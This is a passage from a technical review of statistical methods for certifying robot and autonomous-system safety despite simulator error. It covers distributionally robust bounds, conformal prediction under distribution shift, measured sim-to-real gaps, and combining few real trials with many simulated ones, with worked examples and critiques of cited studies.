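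Their method takes the radius as given. It also assumes that the conditions follow a normal or closely related distribution and that the failure region is convex. It needs the distance from each sample to that region, but a tester who only sees whether a neural policy passed or failed doesn't know the region's shape, which need not be convex.

*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) gives a simpler version of the same idea that works with ordinary simulated rollouts. The method scores each rollout by its safety margin and counts it as a failure if the margin is at most $L\beta$, rather than at most zero. $\beta$ is the radius, and $L$ is the most that the margin can change per unit change in the disturbance. Suppose a change of 1 metre per second in the wind moves a drone at most 0.5 metres closer to a wall, and $\beta$ is 2 metres per second. Then every simulated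 flight that comes within 1 metre of the wall counts as a crash. The radius is again an input, and the tester has to estimate $L$ from data when it can't be derived from the equations.

A radius can come from real measurements of the disturbance. *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (2025) uses a known inequality for a set centred on $N$ real samples. The probability that the true distribution lies outside a small radius $\varepsilon$ is at most $c_1e^{-c_2N\varepsilon^m}$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants and $m$ is the number of dimensions (or 2, if there are fewer). Halving the radius at the same confidence takes four times as much data for a one-dimensional disturbance, such as a single wind speed, and 4,096 times for a disturbance with 12 dimensions.

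*Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) bounds the machine's own behaviour without sampling. Its controller estimates and counteracts model errors while the machine runs, which keeps the behaviour within a radius known in advance. The radius for the surroundings, such as moving obstacles, still comes from samples. Because the method changes the machine to make the bound hold, it doesn't help a tester who has to certify someone else's finished policy.

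### Conformal prediction under a shift

Conformal prediction attaches a guarantee to the predictions of any trained model. The tester computes an error score for each of $m$ calibration examples with known answers and sorts the scores in increasing order. For a permitted miss rate $\epsilon$, the threshold is the score at position $(m+1)(1-\epsilon)$, rounded up. If a new example comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the score is at most the threshold with probability at least $1-\epsilon$.

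This guarantee can fail badly if the calibration examples are simulated and the new ones are real. In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) studied a network that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from a camera image. They calibrated it on computer-generated images and tested it on real ones. On up to 43.5% of the real images, the set of plausible positions and orientations didn't include the true one.

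Instead of widening the threshold by a fixed allowance, Chenni and colleagues used an image-translation network to make the synthetic calibration images look real. The network left the spacecraft's position unchanged, so the labels stayed correct. This reduced the silent failures to at most 3.3% of images. The method required unlabelled real images, and it restored the promised coverage only for permitted miss rates of 10% or more, which is far above the failure rates in most safety requirements.

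*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha, Deshmukh, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023) widens the threshold used to predict, during operation, whether a robot will meet its safety requirement. The method assumes that the total variation distance (or another divergence) between the simulated and real distributions is at most a known number. For total variation, the adjustment is the same as the one for value-at-risk. If the permitted miss rate is 20% and the distance is 14.2%, the tester uses roughly the 94th percentile of the simulated scores instead of the 80th.

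These numbers come from their first example, in which a program predicts the altitude of an F-16 fighter jet. The "real" flights were also simulated, but their noise had a standard deviation of 3.5 feet instead of 3. In 50 repetitions, each with 2,000 calibration flights and 100 test flights, only the widened threshold reached the intended 80% coverage. In a second experiment, also run entirely in a simulator, a robot arm picked up a box whose start position moved by one centimetre in each horizontal direction. Zhao and colleagues estimated the resulting distance from 800 runs under each condition.

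Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, compute a tube that should contain a machine's whole path. They built a tube for a simulated quadcopter with 95% confidence and then allowed for a total variation distance of 0.15, which lowers the guarantee to 80%. To test it, they increased the noise until the distance was about 0.14, and counted how often the prediction error stayed within the threshold:

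| System | Distance allowed for | Guaranteed | Observed, with allowance | Observed, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 0.15 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter, more noise | 0.25 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Unstable oscillator | 0.225 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

The guarantee held in every case with the allowance and failed whenever it was left out. The quadcopter's tubes themselves, though, contained all 10,000 test paths even without the allowance, because other steps in their construction had already made them much too wide. The oscillator's tube had less excess width and contained only 56.5% of paths without the allowance.

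Hashemi and colleagues estimated how far apart the two distributions were from 300,000 trajectories, which was possible because their "real" system was also a simulation. Like Zhao and colleagues, they note that the method gives no guarantee if the total variation distance is at least as large as the permitted failure rate. The method is therefore hard to use when failures must be very rare, as is the total variation inequality.

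Improving the calibration data first can reduce the allowance needed. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026) use a generative model to produce data for changed surroundings, then use robust conformal prediction to cover the remaining discrepancy. They demonstrated the resulting plans in a simulator, so the size of that discrepancy on a physical robot remains to be measured.

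### Randomised simulators and SPiDR

Many robotics engineers deal with simulator errors through domain randomisation. They randomly vary properties such as the robot's mass and the floor's friction between training runs. The policy can't rely on any single value, so it usually works better with the real one. But the training objective is an average over the randomised simulators, so a policy can score well on it and still be unsafe on the real machine.

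*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety allowance to this procedure. It starts from an inequality in which the real system's total cost of unsafe behaviour is at most the average simulated cost plus a multiple of the one-step error. This error is the Wasserstein distance between the next states that the simulators and the real system produce. The multiple grows with the effective number of steps, as in the simulation lemma.

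The one-step error is unknown without real data, so SPiDR uses disagreement between simulators as a substitute. At every step of training, it gives the same state and action to $n$ randomised copies of the simulator and measures how much their next states vary. The cost for training is then

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a)$$

where $c$ is the ordinary safety cost, $v$ is the sum of the variances of the predicted next state's components, and $\lambda$ sets how pessimistic the training is. The policy learns to avoid situations in which small changes to mass or friction have large effects. In simulated tests on three tasks, eight copies were enough to keep the cost within its limit.

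As and colleagues also tested SPiDR on a small race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both machines, while SPiDR's policies stayed within it. On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial without falling. With its default settings, RAMU, an earlier robust training method, followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest.

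These results are encouraging for training, but they don't certify safety. Each policy had five trials on the car or ten on the Go1, and even ten trials without a fall are consistent with a failure probability of up to 26% at 95% confidence. The cost limit also applies to average cost, not to the probability of a rare crash.

The theorem behind SPiDR guarantees that the real cost stays within the limit if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the true one-step error. As and colleagues show that disagreement can provide such a penalty if $\lambda$ is large enough and the real system is within a Kullback-Leibler divergence of $\varepsilon$ from the average of the randomised simulators. Their bound on the one-step error contains a separate term for $\varepsilon$, and adding more simulated copies can't reduce it.

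An example in their appendix shows why ordinary domain randomisation can produce an unsafe policy even when every simulator is close to reality. A policy chooses between two actions. In every simulator, the first leads to an unsafe state 51% of the time and the second 50% of the time. In reality the figures are 52% and 51%, and the safety limit is 51%. Only the unsafe state earns any reward, so training picks the first action, which meets the limit in every simulator but breaks it in reality. Since all the simulators in the example are identical, comparing them can't reveal the error they share. The same would be true of randomised robot simulators if they all had rigid gears and the real robot's gears had play.

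Tangri and Calliess object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and its assumed range of simulators, and doesn't certify a particular policy in the environment where it will run. They would use SPiDR to propose policies and then test each one against real data before deployment.

### An average can hide a certain failure

Randomised parameters cause a further problem when a tester uses them to compute a failure bound. Vincent and colleagues let the simulator draw uncertain parameters at random along with the wind and the start state, so the resulting bound is an average over all of them. Suppose a tester draws the floor's friction uniformly from between 0.500 and 1.000, and a walking robot always falls if the friction is below 0.505 and never falls otherwise. The average failure probability is 1%, so a certificate that the average is at most 1% would be correct. But the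 real floor has one friction value, so the robot either always falls on it or never does. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) formulates its problem with this distinction, drawing many training environments from a distribution and deploying in a single, unknown one.

The average is a sensible figure for a manufacturer that sells robots to many homes whose floors match the assumed distribution, since about 1% of the robots will fall. It is misleading for a single owner, whose robot runs on the same floor every time. If each run had an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one fall in 100 runs would be 63%. With a fixed floor that chance is only 1%, but if the floor is one of the slippery ones, the robot falls all 100 times.

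The average also depends on the range the tester picks. If the tester extends the range of friction from 1.000 to 1.500, adding only safe floors, the average failure probability drops to 0.5%, even though the robot is no safer on its actual floor.

A tester can get a stronger statement from the same kind of rollouts by requiring a lower average failure probability. If more than 5% of the parameter values had a failure probability of at least 1%, the average would exceed 0.05%. So an average below 0.05% guarantees that at least 95% of the values keep the failure probability under 1%. Certifying that average takes 5,990 rollouts without a failure, each with new parameters, compared with 299 for an average of 1%. That many rollouts are easy to run in simulation, but the real floor's parameters could still be among the other 5%.

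A worst-case bound removes that possibility by requiring the policy to pass at every parameter value in the range. The worst case is easy to calculate for the example drone, because more variable wind always means more failures. If the tester knows only that the real spread of the wind is between the simulated value and 20% above it, the worst case is 43 failures in 100,000. A neural policy may not follow such a pattern. It could fail at a medium friction value but pass at both extremes, so the tester has to try many values and assume that the policy also passes at the values between them.

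A tester who uses the worst-case bound may reject a good policy. If the real wind matches the simulator, the drone fails in only 3.2 of 100,000 flights, which meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, but the worst-case bound still exceeds that limit. To pass, the drone would have to handle gusts of 4.46 standard deviations instead of 4. When several parameters are uncertain, the worst case combines the worst value of each. If the drone might also carry the heavier battery that lowers the strongest gust it can handle to 3.6 standard deviations, the worst-case failure rate rises to 135 in 100,000, even if a heavy battery and unusually variable wind rarely occur together.

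Researchers disagree about how much this caution reduces performance in practice. Han and Feng argue that worst-case training, in which they include SPiDR, makes policies overly conservative. On hardware, As and colleagues found little loss. On the Go1, the reward fell about as much from simulation to reality with SPiDR as with ordinary domain randomisation. On the race car, SPiDR did better, because the faster policies from ordinary domain randomisation often overshot the target. However, As and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty can keep a policy away from situations that are uncertain in simulation but safe in reality.

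Han and Feng propose a policy that starts out cautious, estimates from its first real interactions which environment it is in, and takes more risk as that estimate improves. This suits a robot on an unknown but ordinary floor, where a few steps reveal how slippery it is. It helps less with a factor that the simulator never varied, because the policy was never trained to recognise it.

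## Can the gap be measured and built into the simulator?

To allow for the simulator's error, a tester can start by measuring it over a single step. The tester puts the real machine in some state, sends it a command, and compares where it is a moment later with the model's prediction. Each measurement takes only seconds, and the machine doesn't have to crash. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, used such measurements to certify controllers in simulation for a four-legged robot and for the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory that researchers can use remotely.

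### From measured errors to a noisy model

Akella and colleagues modelled both robots as a unicycle, which has only a position and a heading and moves exactly as commanded. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Draw a random position, drive the robot there, stop it and record its state.
2. Send it a random command, consisting of a forward speed and a turning rate.
3. Measure the distance between the robot's state one model step later and the model's prediction. A model step lasts 0.033 seconds for the wheeled robots and 0.1 seconds for the quadruped.
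4. Repeat this $N$ times and keep the largest distance, $\Lambda$.
5. At every step of the model, add a random error, drawn uniformly from all errors no larger than $\Lambda$.
6. Run the controller in this noisy model on random obstacle courses, and accept it if its certified failure probability is low enough.

A theorem covers step 4. For any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr[\text{a new error is at most }\Lambda]\;\ge\;1-\epsilon\quad\text{with confidence at least } 1-(1-\epsilon)^N$$

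The theorem assumes that the measured states and commands are drawn independently from one distribution, and that the new error comes from the same distribution. The result is the same zero-failure formula, derived through the scenario approach, with an error above $\Lambda$ counted as the failure instead of a crash.

| | Wheeled robots | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|
| Measured steps | 600 | 100 |
| Share of single steps covered, at 95% confidence | 99.5% | 97% |
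| Simulated runs in the noisy model | 300 | 300 |
| Certified success rate there, at 95% confidence | 99% | 99% |
| Hardware runs, all successful | 40 | 10 |

The largest error for the wheeled robots was 0.198, which was above the 99.5th percentile of all 2,400 measurements Akella and colleagues had collected. They tried at least ten sets of controllers per robot before some passed, which makes a lucky pass more likely. However, the final controllers' results on 20,000 simulated courses agreed with the certificates.

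They conclude that the procedure produces controllers with "an arbitrarily high probability of realizing desired safe behavior" on hardware. That doesn't follow from the certificates, because one covers a single step of the real robot and the other covers whole runs of a noisy model.

### From one step to 200

A simulated run lasts up to 200 steps. If errors above $\Lambda$ occur independently in 0.5% of steps, the chance that a 200-step run contains none is $0.995^{200}$, or about 37%. For the quadruped, with 97% coverage per step, the chance is 0.2%.

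Without assuming that errors are independent, the tester can use the union bound, which adds up the probabilities of an oversized error at each step. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka, 2026) proves a guarantee of this form for learned models. If each step's error stays within its limit with probability $1-\alpha$, all $k$ steps do so with probability at least $1-k\alpha$. If the probability of an oversized error is 0.5% at each step, the sum reaches 100% after 200 steps, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

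The true share of runs without an oversized error could be much higher than 37%, and as high as 99.5% if all the oversized errors fall in a few runs, such as those on a damaged patch of floor. An oversized error also needn't cause a crash, so the 37% is the share of runs in which the noisy model's assumption would hold throughout, not an estimate of the robot's success rate.

To cover 99% of 200-step runs with the union bound, the tester needs 99.995% coverage per step, which takes about 59,900 measurements. At ten seconds each, including the drive to the next start position, the measurements take a week of continuous operation instead of 100 minutes. Certifying a single controller directly would take 299 complete hardware runs without a failure.

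### Errors that persist

The noisy model can also miss failures even when every real error is smaller than $\Lambda$, because it draws a new random error at each step. Suppose a robot follows a line with an error of at most 1 centimetre per step, and its controller removes a tenth of the remaining displacement at each step. If the errors are independent and uniform, the robot typically stays within a centimetre or two of the line. It would hit an obstacle 8 centimetres from the line in fewer than one in a million runs of 200 steps.

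If the real error is always 1 centimetre towards the obstacle, the displacement climbs towards 10 centimetres. The robot then hits the obstacle on the 16th step of every run, even though the measured bound of 1 centimetre and the certificate for the noisy model are both correct.

Real errors can persist in this way. In their earlier study of a quadruped's gait, Akella and colleagues attributed a shortfall in top speed to the battery, whose falling voltage gradually weakened the motors. An error can also depend on the state, as when a slope pushes the robot towards an obstacle at the bottom.

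Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues bound how far such errors can add up. Suppose each step multiplies an existing deviation by at most $L$ and adds a new error of at most $q$. After $k$ steps, the deviation is at most

$$q\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1}$$

or $qk$ if $L=1$. For the robot on the line, $L$ is 0.9 and the bound never exceeds 10 centimetres, which is the displacement that the constant error approaches. With $L=1$, the bound after 200 steps is 2 metres, and with $L=1.02$ it is 26 metres. A worst-case calculation is therefore useful over many steps only if the controller keeps pulling the machine back on course.

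Another problem is that the measured gap, 0.198, is 30 times the farthest a wheeled robot in the Robotarium experiment can move in one model step (0.0066 metres). The gap combines metres and radians in one distance, and most of it may be heading error. But step 5, as written, spreads the noise over position too. The robot's position would then jump by about 9 centimetres (one standard deviation) along each axis, 30 times a second. No controller could steer such a slow robot past obstacles on a grid of 40-centimetre cells with that much noise. The controllers passed, so the simulations probably applied the noise in another way that Akella and colleagues don't describe.

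### States the controller actually visits

The 99.5% also depends on how often each state and command occurs. Akella and colleagues sent random commands to a robot that had just stopped at a random position, but a controller on an obstacle course sends commands to a moving robot, often close to an obstacle. Suppose the model is badly wrong only for sharp turns, which make up 0.5% of the measurements. If the controller makes a sharp turn in 10% of its steps, 10% of its steps have an oversized error. Errors could also be smaller on the course than in the measurements, since a robot starting from rest may lag behind its command more than one that is already moving.

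*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as circular. The measured error determines the safety margin, the margin changes the controller, and the new controller takes the system to states where the error may be different. The paper gives an example in which this makes a safe system unsafe.

In the example, a system has to keep its position $x$ at zero or above. A positive command raises $x$ in the model but lowers it in reality. During the measurements, a simple controller sends only negative commands, so the real $x$ rises and the system stays safe. The tester measures the model's largest error in each run and chooses a margin $r$ that covers most runs. The new controller uses the model and this margin to keep $x$ from going below zero. When $x$ is at zero, it sends a command of at least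 $r$, which pushes the real $x$ below zero. The model's error at that moment is at least $2r$.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues solve this by changing the controller in stages. At each stage they collect new runs with the current controller, then widen the margin by a bound on how much the error can grow when they switch to the next controller. The method also requires an analysis of how strongly the system's path depends on the margin.

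Other methods try to measure errors in the states the machine will visit. Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues measure them in states drawn from the system's long-run distribution, which stays the same from step to step. They point out that if a run starts from a different distribution, coverage at the first step may not carry over to later ones. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which plans from camera images with a learned model, collects data from runs with varied starts and goals and keeps the planner in regions where it has data. Its guarantee still assumes that errors under the finished controller follow the same distribution as the measured ones.

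### What the hardware runs add

At 95% confidence, forty successful runs show that the wheeled robots' failure probability is at most 7.2%, and ten successful runs show that the quadruped's is at most 26%. Both bounds are far too loose to confirm the 1% limit certified in the noisy model.

The procedure is still a useful filter. A controller that works only for a perfect unicycle is likely to fail in the noisy model, so the tester can reject it without risking a robot. The noisy model's errors average three quarters of $\Lambda$, so if the true errors are mostly much smaller than the largest one measured, the model is also harsher than reality in most steps. The tester can use the same measurements to screen any number of controllers, whereas direct testing needs new hardware runs for each. All 50 hardware runs succeeded without any tuning on the robots. This is encouraging, but Akella and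 colleagues didn't run a controller that had failed the noisy test for comparison.

### Measuring whole runs

A tester can avoid adding up the risks of 200 steps by recording only the largest error in each run. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) does this for errors in a machine's estimate of its own state. The errors within a run can then depend on each other in any way, because the whole run counts as one sample. With 299 runs, the largest recorded error is an upper limit for at least 99% of new runs, with 95% confidence, if the new runs use the same controller and conditions. This limit will be higher than a limit for single steps, because it has to cover the worst step of each run.

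Even when the error at every step is limited, the errors can add up over a run. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, measure how far they add up by comparing complete paths. They give two systems the same inputs, such as start state and wind, and record the largest distance between their paths at any time. Suppose this distance is at most $d$ in a share $1-\delta_1$ of pairs, and the first system keeps a safety margin of at least $c$ in a share $1-\delta_2$ of its runs. Then the second system keeps a margin of at least $c-d$ in a share of at least $1-\delta_1-\delta_2$ of its runs.

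For example, suppose 99% of simulated runs stay at least 50 centimetres away from every obstacle, and the real path stays within 30 centimetres of the simulated one in 99% of pairs. Then at least 98% of real runs stay at least 20 centimetres away. This holds even if the errors persist or all push the system towards an obstacle, because the distance between the paths already includes their combined effect.

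Qin and colleagues prefer comparing paths to measuring the divergence between distributions. Without randomness, a constant offset of 1 centimetre makes the Kullback-Leibler divergence infinite even though the paths nearly coincide. But two systems with identical distributions can produce very different paths if their randomness is independent, so a tester who can't reproduce the same gusts in both runs may measure a large distance between paths even with a perfect simulator.

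In one simulated test with two versions of a car, 50 pairs gave a 95% limit of 0.78 on the distance between paths, and 3,000 pairs gave 0.71. So a few dozen pairs can give a usable 95% limit, but 50 pairs are too few for a 99% limit. The test involved no hardware.

The earlier quadruped study by Akella and colleagues did measure a whole-run gap on hardware. They scored how well the robot reached and held a commanded speed, with a negative score meaning failure. They then searched for the command with the largest difference between simulated and real scores, using Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose each new test, rather than drawing commands at random. The largest expected difference was 0.105 in the laboratory and 0.127 on a ramp, with the values for grass and sand in between.

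The worst expected score in simulation was 0.014, so the robot would have passed based on simulation alone. Subtracting the laboratory gap gave a lower limit of −0.091, which meant the real robot might fail. It did fail in its worst laboratory run, with a score of −0.045. The method bounds an expected score for the worst command, so it doesn't give a probability of failure.

### A bound for every state and command

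Another way to deal with persistent errors and changing controllers is to bound the error for each state $x$ and command $u$, then design the controller for the worst case within those bounds. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, call such a bound a simulation-gap function. Because the bound varies with $x$ and $u$, the controller can be less conservative where the model is more accurate.

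Sangeerth and colleagues compare a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator. They choose sample states so that every possible state lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them, and run both systems for one step from each sample with each command. They then fit a function $g_i$, such as a polynomial, that lies above every measured error in component $i$ of the state. The bound for all states is

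$$\big|f^{\text{sim}}_i(x,u)-f^{\text{model}}_i(x,u)\big|\;\le\;g_i(x,u)+L_i\,\varepsilon$$

The constant $L_i$ limits how fast the error and the fitted function can change between states (a Lipschitz assumption), so $L_i\varepsilon$ accounts for changes between samples. Denser samples tighten the bound. For a simulated pendulum, reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.011 to 0.0022 lowered the largest bound on the velocity error from 0.203 to 0.056.

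The controller then has to meet its safety requirement for every next state within the bound, not just for randomly drawn ones. If it can, it is safe no matter how the errors persist or how often it visits each state. However, it may be able to guarantee safety from fewer start states, as happened with the pendulum. In the other test, a TurtleBot (a small wheeled robot) simulated in Gazebo hit an obstacle when its controller used only the plain model, but reached its target when the controller also used the gap function. Collecting the data and fitting the function took 1.9 hours for the pendulum and 7.3 hours for the TurtleBot. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) replaced the fitted polynomial with a neural network, which can fit more complicated errors. That took about a day and a half for a robot whose state is just two position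 coordinates.

The guarantee that Sangeerth and colleagues describe as 100% correct depends on $L_i$, which they estimate from a finite number of samples. If a foot touches the ground in one state and misses it in a neighbouring one, the error can jump between samples, and the estimate may be too low.

The 2024 method also assumes a simulator without randomness. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) repeated the TurtleBot test 1,000 times from one start state in a simulator with random noise, and the 2024 controller collided 44 times. The paper's new version of the method averages 1,000 repetitions for each state and command, and widens the bound to allow for the sampling error of that average. A controller built with it had no collisions in 1,000 runs. Based on those runs alone, its failure probability in the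 simulator from that start state is at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

The theorem is weaker than this result because it bounds only the error in the average next state. An average path can be safe even if every run crashes. For example, if a robot hits an obstacle on its left in half its runs and one on its right in the other half, its average path goes between them. The stated guarantee of 95.95% also rests on an inequality that applies to one state and command at a time. It therefore doesn't give the probability that the bound holds for all states and commands at once, so the problem of 200 steps arises again.

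At each step, the published bound allows an error of 0.112 in the TurtleBot's position, but the robot moves at most 0.01. Errors as large as the bound allows could carry the robot into an obstacle faster than it can drive away, so no controller could keep it safe in the worst case. Sangeerth and colleagues omit the details of how they built the controller, so it isn't clear what errors it can handle.

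They report 8.7 hours of data collection, which is far too little to cover all the stated positions and headings at the stated spacing. With 441 commands and 1,000 repetitions of each, that would take at least two trillion simulator steps. They may have relied on the fact that a robot on a flat floor moves the same way wherever it starts.

All three versions of the method measure the gap between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator, either Gazebo or PyBullet. The guarantee therefore extends only to the simulator. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator closely matches reality and leave measuring the gap with real data to future work. For a physical machine, the main obstacle would be the number of samples. A drone's state has 12 components, so trying ten values of each gives a trillion states. At one measurement per second, testing a single command in every state would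 take about 32,000 years.

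## Can a few real trials correct a large number of simulated ones?

Measuring a simulator's error for every state and command takes too many samples to be practical on a physical machine. A tester who only wants to know how often the machine fails can instead measure the average difference between real and simulated outcomes over whole runs. Prediction-powered inference, a general statistical method, estimates this difference from a few paired trials, in which the same policy runs under matched conditions once in reality and once in simulation. It then adds the estimated difference to the average outcome of many more simulated runs.

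Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the method for scientists who have a few reliable measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning model. For averages, it uses a formula that survey statisticians already knew as the difference estimator. In robot testing, the simulator supplies the predictions. Let $Y_i$ be the real outcome of paired trial $i$ (1 for a failure, 0 for a success) and $f_i$ its simulated outcome. With $n$ pairs and $N$ extra simulated runs with outcomes $\tilde f_j$, the estimated real failure probability is

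$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

The second term, known as the rectifier, corrects the simulator's average error. Suppose a delivery robot fails in 800 of 10,000 simulated runs, or 8%, and the tester also runs 100 paired trials:

| | Failed in simulation | Safe in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Failed in reality | 8 | 6 |
| Safe in reality | 1 | 85 |

The robot failed 14 times in reality and 9 times in the matching simulations, so the rectifier is 5 percentage points and the estimate is 8% + 5% = 13%. The 95% interval is

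$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}}$$

where $\sigma_{Y-f}^2$ is the variance of the differences and $\sigma_f^2$ the variance of the simulated outcomes. That gives 13% plus or minus 5.1 points. The 100 real outcomes alone would give 14% plus or minus 6.8 points, and a tester without a simulator would need about 176 real trials to match the narrower interval.

The interval is valid however bad the simulator is, because the simulator's average error enters the formula twice, with opposite signs. If a programming error makes the simulated failure rate 30 percentage points too high, the first term is 30 points too high and the rectifier is on average 30 points too low. A bad simulator makes the differences between real and simulated results vary more, which widens the interval but doesn't shift it. So the tester doesn't need to know the size of the simulator's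 error in advance, whereas they would need to know it to widen a bound by an allowance.

The method requires the paired trials and the extra simulated runs to draw their conditions from the same distribution, the one the robot will meet in use. The tester also can't tune the simulator on the pairs used to correct it. The formula with 1.96 is a large-sample approximation, but Angelopoulos and colleagues also give versions that hold for any sample size.

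### Control variates in driving tests

When simulated runs are plentiful, the estimate's precision depends almost entirely on how much the real-minus-simulated differences vary. If real and simulated outcomes have the same variance, these differences vary less than the real outcomes only when the correlation between real and simulated outcomes is above 0.5. Below that, the basic method gives a less precise estimate than the real trials alone.

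Control variates, an older technique, avoid this loss by multiplying every simulated outcome by a weight, which is close to zero when the simulator predicts little. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, applied the technique to driving. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(Y)}{n}\Big(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\Big)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes. With unlimited simulation, the tester saves a share $\rho^2$ of the real trials. A correlation of 0.9 saves 81% of them, and a correlation of 0.5 saves 25%.

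Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip maker NVIDIA, used a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives from their sensor logs, so each real drive had a close simulated copy. For the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, the real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.995. Adding 781 extra simulated drives to 138 pairs cut the variance of the estimate by 82.9% compared with using the 138 real drives alone. Reaching the same precision with only real drives would have taken 807 of them. Even a perfect simulator could have matched the precision of at most 919 real drives, the number of pairs plus extra simulated drives.

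The results were much weaker for a four-legged robot following speed commands. The correlation over 200 pairs was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulated runs reduced the variance by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the pairs to train a network that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. The correlation rose to 0.62, and the variance ended up 6% below that of the 200 real trials alone. They write that the same reduction without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but that figure leaves out the 50 training pairs. Counting them, about 12 more real trials would have had the same effect.

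Intervals from control variates can also be too narrow when there are few pairs, because the tester has to estimate the variance from those same pairs. Suppose a machine fails in 1 of 1,000 simulated runs, but never fails in 60 pairs of real and simulated runs. All 60 differences are zero, so their estimated variance is zero. With 100,000 extra simulated runs, the large-sample formula gives a failure probability of 0.1% plus or minus 0.02 points, although 60 safe real runs are compatible with a failure probability of several percent.

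Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested for this problem on artificial data with a known true mean. With 100 pairs, the share of control-variate intervals that contained the true mean fell below the stated confidence level as the amount of simulated data grew. This happened at the lower confidence levels, where those intervals also looked narrowest. At higher levels they became very wide, because Luo and colleagues' basic version uses Chebyshev's inequality, which gives an interval about 32 times as wide at 99.99% confidence as at 90%.

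### SureSim

Badithela and colleagues proposed SureSim, which applies prediction-powered inference to robot arms. It replaces the large-sample formula with an interval that is valid for any number of trials, and requires only that every score lies within a known range. Their robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on a plate or in a box. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. A trial scored 0 if the arm grasped nothing and 1 if it completed the task, with partial scores in between.

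A single real run rarely matches a single simulated run, because a small change in the object's position can turn a success into a failure. Badithela and colleagues therefore gave the policy the same random seed in real and simulated runs and, for each real start position, averaged 20 simulated runs from nearby positions. They then drew 60 of the objects at random to use as pairs of real and simulated results, computed 90% intervals, and repeated this 100 times.

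| Policy | Correlation | Extra simulated objects | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to pick up a tomato | 0.72 | 700 | 0.104 | 0.054 | about 25% |
| General-purpose, four start positions | 0.59 | 2,100 | 0.138 | 0.090 | about 20% |
| General-purpose, three easier positions | about −0.05 | 2,100 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

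For the tomato policy, the average interval width fell from 0.187 with real trials alone to 0.16 when simulated trials were added. Based on the variances, unlimited simulation could have saved nearly half of the real trials. The actual saving was smaller, probably in part because the interval is guaranteed to hold for small samples. That guarantee has to allow for the full range of possible values, and the difference between a real and a simulated score can range from −1 to 1, while a real score only ranges from 0 to 1.

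In the second case, most of the gain came from the first 500 extra objects. Badithela and colleagues also reused their simulated results to imitate up to 50,000 extra runs, and the interval stopped shrinking within the first 5,000. By then, nearly all the uncertainty came from the 60 pairs. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Chen, Mahboob and Weng raise this as a general objection to such methods, because simulated data keep getting cheaper to produce but the gains don't keep growing as more are added.

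The third case matters most for safety. Without the difficult fourth position, the policy's score in real trials averaged 0.98, so it almost never failed. Its few real failures were unrelated to those in simulation, and the correction only added noise.

The extra simulated objects also came from a different set than the real ones. Badithela and colleagues took them from RoboCASA, a public library of 3D models, and removed those with no counterpart among the 120 real objects. Their theorem assumes that both groups come from one distribution, and they acknowledge that they could only approximate this. In the second case, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the library objects. Almost all of that difference carries over into the estimate, which is about 0.78, although the average real score was 0.825. If the library objects are harder to grasp, the rectifier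 can't correct for that, because it compares real and simulated scores only on the paired objects.

### Extensions from 2026

Pairing each real trial with a matching simulated run is often the hardest part. A tester may not know exactly where the objects were in a real trial, or may have simulated a different version of the policy. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) replace the matching simulated run with a neural network that predicts the real outcome from a description of the situation. They train it mostly on simulated or older data and correct its predictions with real trials left out of its training data.

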